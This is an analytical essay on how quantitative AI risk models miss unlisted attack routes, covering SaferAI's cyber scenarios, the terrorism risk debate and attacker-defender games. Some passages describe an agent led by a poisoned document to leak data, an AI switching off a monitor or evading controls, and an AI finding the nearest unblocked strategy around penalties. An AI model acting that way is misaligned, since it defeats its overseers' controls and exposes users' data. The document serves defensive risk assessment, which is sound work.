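# Modeling unlisted attack routes in quantitative AI risk estimates

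## How an AI risk estimate is built and where unlisted routes drop out

A quantitative AI risk estimate measures the harm that an AI system may cause over some period, for instance as an expected loss in dollars per year. Analysts list scenarios in which the system could cause harm, estimate how likely and how damaging each one is, and combine the results. Nuclear engineers have used this method for decades. Several research groups are now applying it to AI so that developers and regulators can compare a system's risk with a limit they set in advance.

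An AI risk estimate built from a list of scenarios covers only those scenarios. Here, a *route* is a sequence of steps an adversary takes to cause a harm. Listed routes are those named and estimated in the risk model. Unlisted routes are all the others, and an adversary can search for them.

Three kinds of adversary matter here. The first is people who misuse a model, such as an extortion gang that has an AI system write its malware. The second is outsiders who attack an AI system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a case in which someone adds a doctored document to the texts an AI agent consults, and the agent later forwards confidential data to a stranger. The third is the AI system itself, when it pursues a goal its operators did not intend and evades their controls.

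This notion of an adversary is wider than the usual one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) reserves the term "threat modeling" for cases where someone specifically intends to cause harm, such as cybercrime or terrorism. An AI system that switches off a monitor to finish a task need not intend harm, but it still searches for a way past the safeguards, which is what matters for a list of scenarios.

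### Risk as a list of scenarios

The definition that AI risk modelers start from is 45 years old. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario sᵢ gets a probability pᵢ and a measure of damage xᵢ, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

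R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They disliked the shorthand "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. An analyst who keeps the triplets separate can draw a curve of the probability that damage will reach or exceed each level.

The weak spot is N, the number of scenarios on the list. Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic of reactor safety studies who objected that the real list is infinite, while any analysis is finite, and who worried about the scenarios the analysts failed to think of. They accepted the point and proposed an "other" category for the missing scenarios. But they denied that it counted against reactors in particular, since any alternative to building them also needs a risk analysis, with the same limitation. That reply works if the analyses of both options leave out similar amounts of risk. There is little reason to expect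 that when one option is a familiar technology and the other is a new and very general one.

They also observed that the entries on such a list are really categories. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. A route can therefore be missing in two ways. Suppose a model has an entry for attacks through a company's public-facing web application, and an attacker finds a previously unreported flaw in such an application. The flaw is an unlisted *instance* of a listed type, so the model includes the attack under that entry, though the analyst may have set the probability too low. An unlisted *class* is a type of attack that nobody named, so the model has no entry that covers it. The split between the two depends on how broadly the analyst defined the categories.

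Nuclear regulators call the uncertainty from what lies beyond N *completeness uncertainty*. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines it as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model does not account for. (PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is the scenario-based method that the nuclear industry uses.) The manual divides completeness uncertainty into omissions that analysts know about and omissions that they do not.

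Known omissions are common in reactor studies. A study may have no earthquake model. Analysts may have skipped accidents during shutdown, or fires started by an earthquake, because resources were short or the contribution looked negligible. They usually leave out ageing and organizational factors because experts have not agreed on how to model them. In all these cases the analyst can extend the model or run a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation meant to show that the missing piece cannot matter much. Neither is possible for a contributor nobody has recognized, so for unknown omissions Drouin and colleagues turn to other means, such as safety margins.

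For AI, the unknown part of the risk may be larger than the known part. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophic events into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Regulators who worry that a new drug may harm the liver already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and mostly need to find out how often the drug causes it. For frontier AI, Carpenter and colleagues argue, nobody can list all the events that would need probabilities. They propose that teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and losses of each, in repeated rounds. Each round moves some events from the unimagined group to the imagined one, but the list is never complete.

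### A worked model: SaferAI's cyber scenarios

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit organization that works on AI risk management, published one of the first systematic procedures for producing such numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
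3. Estimate those quantities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI (the baseline).
4. Pick indicators of AI capability, which in practice means benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity changes as the scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates by random sampling from the ranges that the experts gave.

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the steps to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

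The first step starts from a grid of actors, targets and attack types. Actors range from OC1, hobbyist hackers, to OC5, the most capable state services. Targets come from American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors. Attack types come from a study of real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI, and include phishing, malware and denial of service. The methodology paper gives 560 possible combinations, which equals the product of five actor levels, the sixteen sectors on the American list and seven attack types.

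The 560 scenarios were too many to model in detail, so the SaferAI team narrowed them down. They favored attacks that were prevalent in historical data and removed unrealistic pairings, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defense targets. They also dropped near-duplicates and scenarios in which they expected AI to make no appreciable difference. The team merged the sectors into four broad groups and worked with cybersecurity experts to rewrite the attack types as fuller sequences, so the nine final scenarios are not simply nine cells of the original grid.

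| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Financially attractive, data-rich organizations | Social engineering, business email fraud |
| OC2 | Same | Bought credentials, data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | Same | Phishing, credential-stealing malware |
| OC3 | Same | Denial of service |
| OC3 | Same, small enterprises | Exploit of a public-facing application, ransomware |
| OC3 | Same, large enterprises | Exploit of a public-facing application, ransomware |
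| OC4 | Critical infrastructure, small facility | Move from office network to control systems, sabotage |
| OC4 | Critical infrastructure, large facility | Move from office network to control systems, sabotage |
| OC5 | Espionage and state-interest targets | Shape-changing malware, data theft |

Expected annual damage for each scenario is the product of four factors: the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Estimating the third factor takes the most work. The team split that probability into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into fourteen "tactics", such as gaining initial access, moving through the network and getting data out. They then joined the steps with logic gates.

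An AND gate joins steps that are all necessary. If each step's probability assumes success in the step before, the attack succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

An OR gate joins alternatives any one of which is enough. If the alternatives are independent, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

A third gate, CHOICE, is for alternatives where taking one rules out the rest. A thief might send data out in disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both would risk exposure.

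In an invented example, an attacker has two ways into a network, which succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and must then run malicious code, which works half the time. The OR gate gives a probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 for getting in, and the AND gate gives 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22 for the whole attack. With 100 such attackers, each making five attempts a year, and $200,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $22 million a year.

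When the team ran the real models with the AI capabilities of October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues call the figures illustrative and advise against using the exact values for decisions yet.

### Where unlisted routes drop out

Routes first drop out at the pruning stage. Six of the nine scenarios concern financially attractive organizations, none concerns the group that contains transport and emergency services, and all the actors are people. These are known omissions in the sense used in nuclear risk analysis, because the discarded combinations are identified and an analyst could still put a bound on them.

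Preferring prevalent attacks makes sense because the baseline rests on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, which exist only for attacks that have happened. Murray and colleagues also asked which attacks AI might newly make possible, for example by scaling up attempts until a previously sufficient defense fails. Still, they say the selection process was biased toward historically common scenarios.

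More routes drop out when analysts divide a scenario into finer steps. An expert estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can consider any method, but once the model splits "getting in" into phishing and software exploits, the estimate covers only those two. The methodology paper acknowledges that explicit pathways will inevitably miss possibilities that a broader judgment might have covered, and it advises analysts to stop splitting when a further split would add more error than it removes. For the most capable attackers, the team kept initial access as a single step because the methods are often unknown or highly varied. This gives decent protection against unlisted instances, and even against an unlisted class of entry, but none against an attack whose overall shape is not among the nine modeled.

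Omitting unlisted routes affects the calculation at the gates. Networks of this kind normally contain a *leak term*, the chance that an event happens through a cause the network does not contain. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero "for simplicity", though they acknowledge in a footnote that the term is important and that they "do not claim to have included all possible paths to success". In the invented example, a leak of 0.1 on getting in would raise the OR gate's probability to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.496, the attack's chance of success to 0.248, and the expected damage to $24.8 million.

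For AND gates the zero is a stronger assumption, because it means that an attacker who fails at any required step cannot succeed. Suppose the model requires the intruder to get from an ordinary account to an administrator's, and the intruder finds an administrator's password in a public code repository. If the experts did not have that shortcut in mind when they estimated this step, the model leaves it out. The team limited this error by excluding any tactic whose failure would not clearly stop the attack, so the remaining error comes from shortcuts that an inventive attacker would look for but neither the team nor its experts considered.

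Murray and colleagues also leave out attacks that are new in every respect. Experts told the team that AI might lead new actors to attack new targets by new means, and the methodology paper gives the example of an AI agent that attacks autonomous vehicles with AI-driven worms. The team justifies the omission by arguing that novel scenarios "likely represent a fairly small part of the risk universe" over the next 12 months, from December 2025 to about the end of 2026.

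This is plausible as a claim about how often each kind of attack happens, since criminals who earn well from ransomware have little reason to invent something else in any given year. It is weaker as a claim about damage, because one attack of a new kind can do more damage than many familiar ones. The same paper warns that its method probably understates total risk where losses have fat tails, meaning that rare extreme events account for much of the expected harm. It also states the 12-month judgment as a belief and gives no estimate to support it.

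The companion paper treats new attacks as a problem of method. For example, unskilled hackers might use AI to attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of such actors and the number of their attempts are both zero, and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so modelers would have to choose absolute values with nothing to base them on. Murray and colleagues call this a known unknown because they can at least describe the attack. They call entirely novel AI-enabled threats unknown unknowns, which would need a different modeling approach.

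The team found that experts could give credible estimates only for scenarios described in fine detail, and a single risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work. They therefore chose depth and acknowledge that breadth suffered. This matters little for some uses, such as identifying which step of a ransomware attack AI makes easier or deciding which defense to fund first, because a missing scenario elsewhere does not change the answer.

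Omitting routes matters much more when somebody wants an estimate of total risk. The methodology paper suggests that regulators could set limits with a basket of representative scenarios, provided they first identify how each scenario relates to the broader category it stands for. The paper does not work out how to do this. A decision-maker needs that relationship to get from nine scenarios to a statement about cyber risk as a whole, and it has to account for everything that pruning and the zero leak terms removed.

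The nine scenarios also cover only one of the three adversaries, people who misuse a model. Murray and colleagues believe the methodology can extend to loss of control, in which the AI system itself is the adversary, though they have tested it in depth only on cyber offense. They note that loss of control has no baseline, since there is no scenario without the AI system. An analyst who prunes by historical prevalence would have very little historical data to use.

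### A wider index with a buffer

"PRA for AI", a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, instead gives up detail on any single pathway for broader coverage. Assessors start with the AI system rather than past attacks, and go through its capabilities, specialist knowledge, affordances (its tools, access and surroundings) and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what new harms would become possible if it rose to its highest plausible level while the rest stayed fixed. They can then check pairs of items for harms that neither would produce alone.

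Such an index can reveal classes of route that no incident report contains, and it can cover all three adversaries. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that an AI system, unlike the hardware in a classical risk study, can itself discover and exploit failure modes that nobody knew about. They call full enumeration impossible, describe their method as structured sampling, and expect assessors to add hazards to those the framework supplies.

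This method is less precise because assessors place each scenario in one of six bands of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood, most of which span a factor of ten. For each group of items, the final report card shows the highest risk level that any scenario reached. Unlike with SaferAI's product of factors, leaving a route off the list changes the result only if that route would have ranked above everything already there. Omitting one severe route can therefore change the result a great deal, even though omitting a hundred modest ones would not change it at all.

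For risks that nobody is aware of, Wisakanto and colleagues call for repeated reassessment and for "ample buffer" in the assessed risk. The report card's levels come from the scenarios that assessors complete, so they must decide for themselves how large the buffer should be.

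## Why an attacker's choice of route is not random error

The right size for such a buffer depends on how adversaries come to use unlisted routes. If they find these routes by chance at a steady rate, an analyst can estimate that rate once and add it to the total. But if they search for them, the amount to add depends on what the defenders have just done to the listed routes.

### Three routes and two models of the attacker

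Suppose attackers want to get confidential data from an AI service, and the service's risk model lists two ways to do it. Route A succeeds in 2% of attempts and route B in 1%. A third route, which the defenders have not thought of, succeeds in 20%. A gap that wide is plausible because the defenders have worked only on A and B.

The risk per attempt depends on how attackers divide themselves among the routes. One assumption is *random residual error*: attackers use unlisted routes at a rate unrelated to what the list contains. If 60% of attempts use A, 35% use B and 5% use the unlisted route, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

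0.60 × 2% + 0.35 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.55%

The alternative is *adversarial selection*, the tendency of an adversary to choose, or search for, the routes that defenders have not covered. Let f be the share of attackers who find the unlisted route and use it, and let the rest use A, the better of the two routes they know. With f = 0.3, the risk per attempt is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

Now the operators fix most of A's flaws, and its success rate drops from 2% to 0.1%. Under random residual error, the shares stay at 60%, 35% and 5%, so risk falls to 1.41%, a cut of almost half. Under selection, the attackers who relied on A switch to B, and risk falls only to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%. This assumes that none of them start searching. If some do and f increases to 0.4, risk rises to 8.6%, which is higher than before the fix.

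| Assumption | Risk per attempt before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Random residual error | 2.55% | 1.41% |
| Selection, f stays at 0.3 | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Selection, f rises to 0.4 | 7.4% | 8.6% |

Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from a bad guess about the share of attempts that use the unlisted route. An analyst who set that share at 31% instead of 5% would also get 7.4% before the fix, and would then predict a fall to 6.6%, close to the selection figure. A fixed share can therefore get the level right if the analyst happens to choose it well, but it can never produce the third row, because with a fixed share an improvement to A cannot raise the total.

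### When closing a route raises the risk

Write u for the success rate of the unlisted route and m for that of the best listed route. The risk per attempt under selection is

R = f·u + (1 − f)·m

After the defenders close or weaken the best listed route, the best one remaining succeeds at rate m′, and a share f′ of attackers now use the unlisted route:

R′ = f′·u + (1 − f′)·m′

Setting R′ equal to R and solving for f′ gives the share at which the closure achieves nothing:

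f* = f + (1 − f) · (m − m′) / (u − m′)

The formula holds as long as the unlisted route is better than the best remaining listed one. In the example, f* = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 / 0.19, or about 0.337, so the closure backfires once 0.01 / 0.19 of the displaced attackers, or one in nineteen, find the unlisted route.

Under selection, lowering A below 1% does not reduce risk any further, because everyone who had used A has already moved to B. Under random residual error, lowering A from 1% to 0.1% appears to cut risk by another 0.54 percentage points. If the defenders closed both listed routes completely, the remaining risk would be 1% under random residual error and at least 6% under selection.

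These figures are all per attempt, but closing a route can also change the number of attempts. Take 100 attackers making one attempt each. Before the fix, they achieve 7.4 successes on average. Suppose half of the 70 who relied on A give up when they lose it, and the other half turn to B. The remaining 65 attackers then achieve 6.35 successes on average, so deterrence has reduced total harm even though the risk per attempt has risen from 7.4% to 9.8%. News of an easy route can instead increase the number of attempts by drawing in new attackers. In SaferAI's risk models, the number of actors does not depend on the chance of success, though Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance should attract more of them.

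A leak term of zero assigns no risk to unlisted routes. A positive leak term would be an improvement, but it still treats unlisted routes as random residual error if the analyst keeps it fixed while defenders close the listed routes.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

Terrorism analysts debated this problem long before AI risk modelers faced it. A 2004 presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security to assess the threat from biological weapons regularly, and the department based its 2006 assessment on probabilistic risk analysis. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment and objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events. The committee wanted models in which terrorists observe American defenses and choose whatever best serves their aims.

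Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the department's approach. Their starting point was a formula common in homeland security:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence

They agreed that the first factor is the hardest to estimate, and suggested asking experts for comparisons instead of absolute numbers. An expert who has no idea how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years can still judge whether a "dirty bomb" made from hospital material is more likely than an improvised nuclear device.

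Ezell and colleagues told critics who thought intelligence too patchy for probabilities that governments act on it anyway, and that words hide disagreement about how likely an attack is. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board that produced the estimate, meant odds of 65–35 in favor of an attack, but the State Department understood something much lower. When Kent asked the other board members what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80–20 in favor to 80–20 against.

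The objection that matters for unlisted routes is that terrorists shift their preferences when defenses change. To address this, Ezell and colleagues proposed that experts assess probabilities for a baseline of present defenses, motives and capabilities, then reassess them after each new defense. They argued that every probability is conditional on what the assessor knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" between conditioning on that baseline and conditioning on the state of a machine. For instance, if airliners carry countermeasures against shoulder-fired missiles, experts should lower the probability of a missile attack. They also conceded that it is nearly impossible to learn whether terrorists have noticed a new defense, and advised showing decision-makers the revised risk beside the baseline risk.

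This kind of reassessment would correct the random-error model in the three-route example, provided the experts realize that some displaced attackers will start searching. But whoever decides whether to pay to fix route A needs the new shares before the fix, and a baseline estimate does not contain them.

Two years earlier, in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox had objected that the product formula ignores correlations among its three factors, and that direct guesses about an intelligent opponent's actions can mislead when nobody has modeled how that opponent pursues a goal. Brown and Cox then answered Ezell and colleagues with a series of small counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011).

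Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker assumes that the defenders have prepared for the top two and that the bottom two are too hard, so it carries out the third. Because of the ranking, the top two attacks now have a probability of zero. A different attacker, unsure what would work, tries whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed. Whichever attack they put first is then the one that happens, so a random number generator would predict the attack as well as the experts. The experts could produce the same ranking in both cases, so estimating the risk also requires knowing the attacker's decision rule.

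Secrecy does not solve the problem, as Brown and Cox show with an example in which an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that one plan has a 30% chance of success and the other a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would reduce the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would reduce the deaths from either to 200,000. Using a conventional analysis, the defender would predict that the attacker will choose the 60% plan and would protect heavily against it.

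But suppose the attacker can investigate the 60% plan beforehand and find out for certain whether it would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker goes ahead. With probability 0.4 it would not, and the attacker falls back on the 30% plan. The expected number of lives saved by each defense is then

- everything on the 60% plan: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- protection split between both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

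The conventional analysis therefore leads to the worse defense, even though both of its success probabilities are correct. The mistake is predicting the attacker's choice from what the defender knows today. If the research had been less informative, for example moving the 60% estimate only to 80% or 40%, the attacker would have chosen the same plan either way, and concentrating the defense would have been right.

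So the probability that the attacker uses the 30% plan is 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what the attacker can research. It is 0.3 if the attacker can check both plans and prefers this one when both would work. Brown and Cox call these three values an *uncertainty set*, meaning the probabilities that the defender's knowledge does not rule out. They recommend choosing a defense that limits the worst expected loss across the set, a method called robust optimization.

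The paper's own numbers do not support its further conclusion that the defender faces the least risk when the attacker can check both plans. An attack then happens only 72% of the time, but every attack succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is also 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) if the attacker can check only the 60% plan, and it is 60% without useful research. Checking the second plan as well only removes failed attempts. Risk estimates based on incident counts may therefore be misleading, because a better-informed attacker may make fewer attempts without succeeding less often.

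Their last counterexample concerns data. A defender has records of two types of attack, here X and Y, and sees that X has succeeded four times as often. The attackers know something the defender does not, which is who carried out each attack:

| Attackers | Type X, successes | Type Y, successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
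| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both elite and ordinary attackers succeed more often with Y than with X. X looks more dangerous only because the elite mostly chose it, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the defender strengthens X and attackers move to Y, each group's success rate roughly doubles, whereas the defender expected the rate to fall by about three quarters. Anyone who takes baseline success rates for AI-assisted attacks from incident reports risks the same mistake, because those rates depend on which attackers have chosen which method so far.

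Ezell and Collins (2011) replied in a one-page letter to the journal, which Brown and Cox quote in their answer. Ezell and Collins called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider terrorists' knowledge when assessing the probability of an attack. They also objected that "simple toy examples" did not prove the alternative methods would work at full scale, and that Brown and Cox had merely repackaged limitations Ezell and colleagues had already identified.

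Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot condition on knowledge they do not have. If the attacker can tell apart two situations that look identical to the analyst, and acts differently in each, then the analyst's knowledge cannot determine what the attacker will do. A toy example can still refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough.

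Their logic is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they suggest. An analyst who does not know what the attacker found out may still know what the attacker *could* find out, and can work from that. Brown and Cox do this when they derive the figures 0.6 and 0.4, and they say in the first paper that modeling an attacker's future information is possible and important. Ezell and colleagues accept that probabilities must change when defenses do. The remaining dispute is whether an expert's single number for each attack, given current defenses, is good enough for choosing future ones. The two-plan case shows that it can fail.

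In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied both kinds of model to the screening of shipping containers for radiological material. Parnell had chaired the committee that criticized the department. They found that estimating the probabilities of an attacker's decisions directly is complex, mainly because the attacker adapts to the defender. Models that represent the attacker's decisions explicitly break that judgment into parts and show how risk changes with each defense.

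An analyst facing unlisted routes is in a worse position than either side in the two-plan case, where both sides know both plans and the only secret is whether one of them works. A defender who has never thought of the third route in the earlier example cannot say what an attacker might learn about it, and so needs some other source of information to write down the uncertainty set.

Brown and Cox also claimed that expert forecasts of political conflict tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Ezell and Collins objected, pointing to a Pentagon-funded crisis-forecasting system that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox responded with an evaluation of that system. It found that naive models could nearly reach such targets by predicting that whatever happened last period would happen again, but such models miss every new conflict. Cyber risk models that start from past incidents can fail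 in the same way.

### How readily attackers change routes

The importance of this effect depends on how often attackers switch routes in practice. The best-known evidence comes from airports, which installed metal detectors and tightened passenger screening in the early 1970s. Enders and Sandler (1993) analyzed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. CrimeSolutions, the US National Institute of Justice's register of evaluated crime policies, summarizes a meta-analysis of five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about 6 per period and other terrorist attacks rose by about 6.8. The combined effect was not statistically significant.

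This looks like almost complete substitution, though the five studies cover much the same years and the same few policies. Attack counts also don't measure how much harm each attack did. Ordinary crime moves much less. Across evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting, crime shifted elsewhere in only about a quarter of the observations, and nearby places also became safer about as often. Many offenders take an easy opportunity when they meet one and do not look for another when it disappears, so their f′ stays close to f.

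The airport studies could detect the shift away from hijacking only because incident databases already had categories for kidnapping and assassination. If terrorists had switched to a type of attack that nobody was counting, the same data would have shown fewer hijackings and no increase in any other attack.

Cyber criminals change methods too. Murray and colleagues mention the Cl0p ransomware group, which was once known for "double extortion" (encrypting a victim's files and also stealing them) but now increasingly only steals them. Because methods change, they expect to revise and retire their models constantly, and Touzet and colleagues warn that models built on past attacks soon go out of date. SaferAI's models leave out improvements in defense because the modelers think attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. So nobody has yet used these models to ask where attackers would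 go after a route is closed.

Most cyber criminals do not search very hard for new ways to attack. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, examined records of attacks on more than a million computers. For each version of a program, one vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks, and attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, attribute this delay to the large fixed cost of developing an exploit. An attacker who already has one that works on enough machines gains little by building a second.

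For attackers like these, random residual error is a fair approximation while their current method still works, but a poor one after that method is closed off. Allodi and Massacci found that the rate at which new exploits arrive depends on how often the software is updated, rather than on time or on knowledge of the vulnerability. That fits attackers who keep using the same exploit until an update disables it. Attackers can also use a new route without finding it themselves. One searcher can develop an exploit and sell it, and attackers who only copy known methods will then use it too, so f can jump.

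Both studies also describe attackers for whom new exploits were expensive. An AI system that writes exploits cheaply would remove this reason to wait, so data from before such systems existed may understate how fast attackers move now.

Residual error is most clearly random for accidents. Earthquakes do not adapt to building codes, and Brown and Cox accept conventional risk assessment for natural hazards and engineered systems. Much AI risk is also accidental. When a model misreads a medical record or an employee pastes a secret into the wrong window, closing one path to the error does not make anyone try another. Past rates of unforeseen accidents are then a reasonable guide to future rates, provided that the system and its uses have not changed much.

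An AI system that pursues an unintended goal also searches for routes its designers haven't blocked. The Alignment Forum essay *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how, when designers penalize a behavior they dislike, the system settles on the most similar behavior that escapes the penalty. If the goal is human happiness and the designers forbid giving people heroin, the system finds another drug or trick with much the same effect. The argument applies only if the system is searching for ways to meet some criterion, what it optimizes differs from what its designers want, and the domain is too rich for them to describe every neighboring option. In tic-tac-toe, they could list every square, so there would be no unlisted route.

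Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to assessing a controller that might rewrite its own logic while running. The selection formula still applies, but f means something different. With human attackers, f is the share of a varied population that finds the route. Copies of one AI model are much more alike, so f is closer to the probability that the model finds the route. The expected risk in the example is still 7.4% per attempt, but an operator would face either 2% everywhere or 20% everywhere and would not know which.

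### Four tests for an estimate

The example and the dispute suggest four questions to put to any method for estimating the risk from unlisted routes:

- *Substitution*: when a listed route closes, does the estimate account for attackers who move to another?
- *Effort*: does the estimate rise when searching gets cheaper?
- *Disclosure*: does the estimate stay valid once the attacker has read it?
- *Evidence*: could an observation change the estimate?

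By definition, random residual error cannot account for attackers switching routes when one is closed. The selection formula accounts for this fully only if the analyst lets f change after a closure. If f stays at 0.3, the formula captures a switch from route A to route B, which both sides can foresee, but misses a switch to an unlisted route.

For effort, the analyst needs some link between f and the amount of searching. Suppose every hour of search has the same small chance q of finding the unlisted route, independently of the hours before. After n hours, the share of attackers who have found it is

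f = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Whatever q is, if the present amount of searching gives f = 0.3, doubling it gives f = 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and a risk of 11.2% per attempt. Ten times as much searching gives f = 0.97 and a risk of 19.5%, close to the full 20%. Real searches are less regular than this, since attackers learn from failures and may run out of ideas. But a method that leaves out search effort will give the same estimate even if searching becomes ten times cheaper. In SaferAI's models, cost mainly affects the number of attempts, so cheaper AI labor would add attempts on the nine listed scenarios but none on an unlisted one.

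Regulators may want developers to publish their risk estimates. Attackers could then see which routes the defenders have studied and avoid them. In the three-route example, the risk rises by 1.8 percentage points for every ten points that publication adds to f. An estimate remains valid after publication if it already assumes that the attacker has read it, as a worst-case figure of 20% would.

A self-fulfilling ranking also passes the disclosure test, so a test of evidence is needed too. If attackers take whichever route the experts rank first, their attacks will confirm any ranking, and nobody can tell from those attacks that it was arbitrary.

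In the three-route example, evidence could distinguish the two assumptions. The unlisted route accounts for 5% of attempts and 39% of successes under random residual error, and for 30% of attempts and 81% of successes under selection with f = 0.3. If investigators traced 20 randomly chosen attempts, they would expect about one to use the unlisted route under random error and six under selection. A random sample is hard to get because, as Murray and colleagues point out, attackers reveal little and mostly about their successes, while victims can report only the attacks they detect. Investigators also add each unlisted route they identify to the list, so the count of unlisted attempts describes routes attackers have already used and gives only indirect evidence about the ones they will look for next.

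Even a clear prediction about a listed route can be hard to check when attackers can switch to another route. One of SaferAI's models predicts many more double-extortion attacks per ransomware actor once AI systems master BountyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for threat-intelligence firms to notice. If no rise appears, the model may have overestimated how much AI helps attackers, or the gangs may have followed Cl0p and stopped encrypting files. To tell which, an observer would have to count the attacks that the scenario leaves out.

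## Attacker-defender games, with and without moves the defender can name

Game theory is one way to build substitution into a risk estimate. An analyst writes down what the attackers want and can do, then works out which route they would choose against each possible defense, so the predicted route depends on the defense. This replaces asking experts how often attackers will use each route.

### The sequential game

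In the simplest version, the defender moves first and commits to a defense d, such as fixing route A. The attacker observes d and picks the attack a that serves it best. The defender can foresee this, so it works backwards. For each defense it could choose, it finds the attacker's best reply, and then it picks the defense whose best reply does the least harm. If the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, and L(d, a) is the expected loss, the defender looks for the d that achieves

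min over d of [ max over a of L(d, a) ]

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Suppose the operators in the three-route example know only routes A and B, and fixing a route cuts its success rate to 0.1%:

| Defense | Route A | Route B | Attacker's best reply | Risk per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | A | 2% |
| Fix B | 2% | 0.1% | A | 2% |
| Fix A | 0.1% | 1% | B | 1% |
| Fix both | 0.1% | 0.1% | Either | 0.1% |

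Fixing B alone does not reduce the risk, because attackers prefer A as long as it is open. If the residual error were modeled as random, with 35% of attempts using B whatever the defenders do, the same fix would appear to cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points.

Larger models use a map of the network instead of a list of routes. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) uses an attack graph, in which each point is a vulnerability or a compromised component and each link is an exploit that leads from one to the next. The intruder is already somewhere in the network and decides at each point where to go next, following a Markov decision process (the "MDP" of the title), a standard model of step-by-step choices. The defender places a limited number of detectors, and the intruder advances a random number of steps before the defender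 next intervenes. The payoff is the chance that the intruder reaches a critical asset in that time.

Kouam and Rass solve the game for an intruder who knows where the detectors are, for one who has only probabilistic beliefs about them, and for one who knows nothing. On attack graphs of a computer network and two industrial robots, their optimized detector placements clearly beat simple rules of thumb. The full-knowledge version passes the disclosure test for every path on the graph because it assumes the intruder has seen the defense.

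A graph also includes some routes that no analyst wrote down as a scenario, because the intruder can combine known exploits in any order the links allow. But analysts build the graph from threat modeling, penetration tests and vulnerability scans. If all of these miss an exploit, the graph omits every path that depends on it.

### Adversarial risk analysis

To solve a sequential game, the defender has to know what the attacker values and how likely the attacker thinks each attack is to succeed. Rios and Rios Insua call this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, because terrorists and governments try to conceal this information. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) add in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that game theory tends to recommend expensive protection, since it assumes an opponent who will do as much damage as possible.

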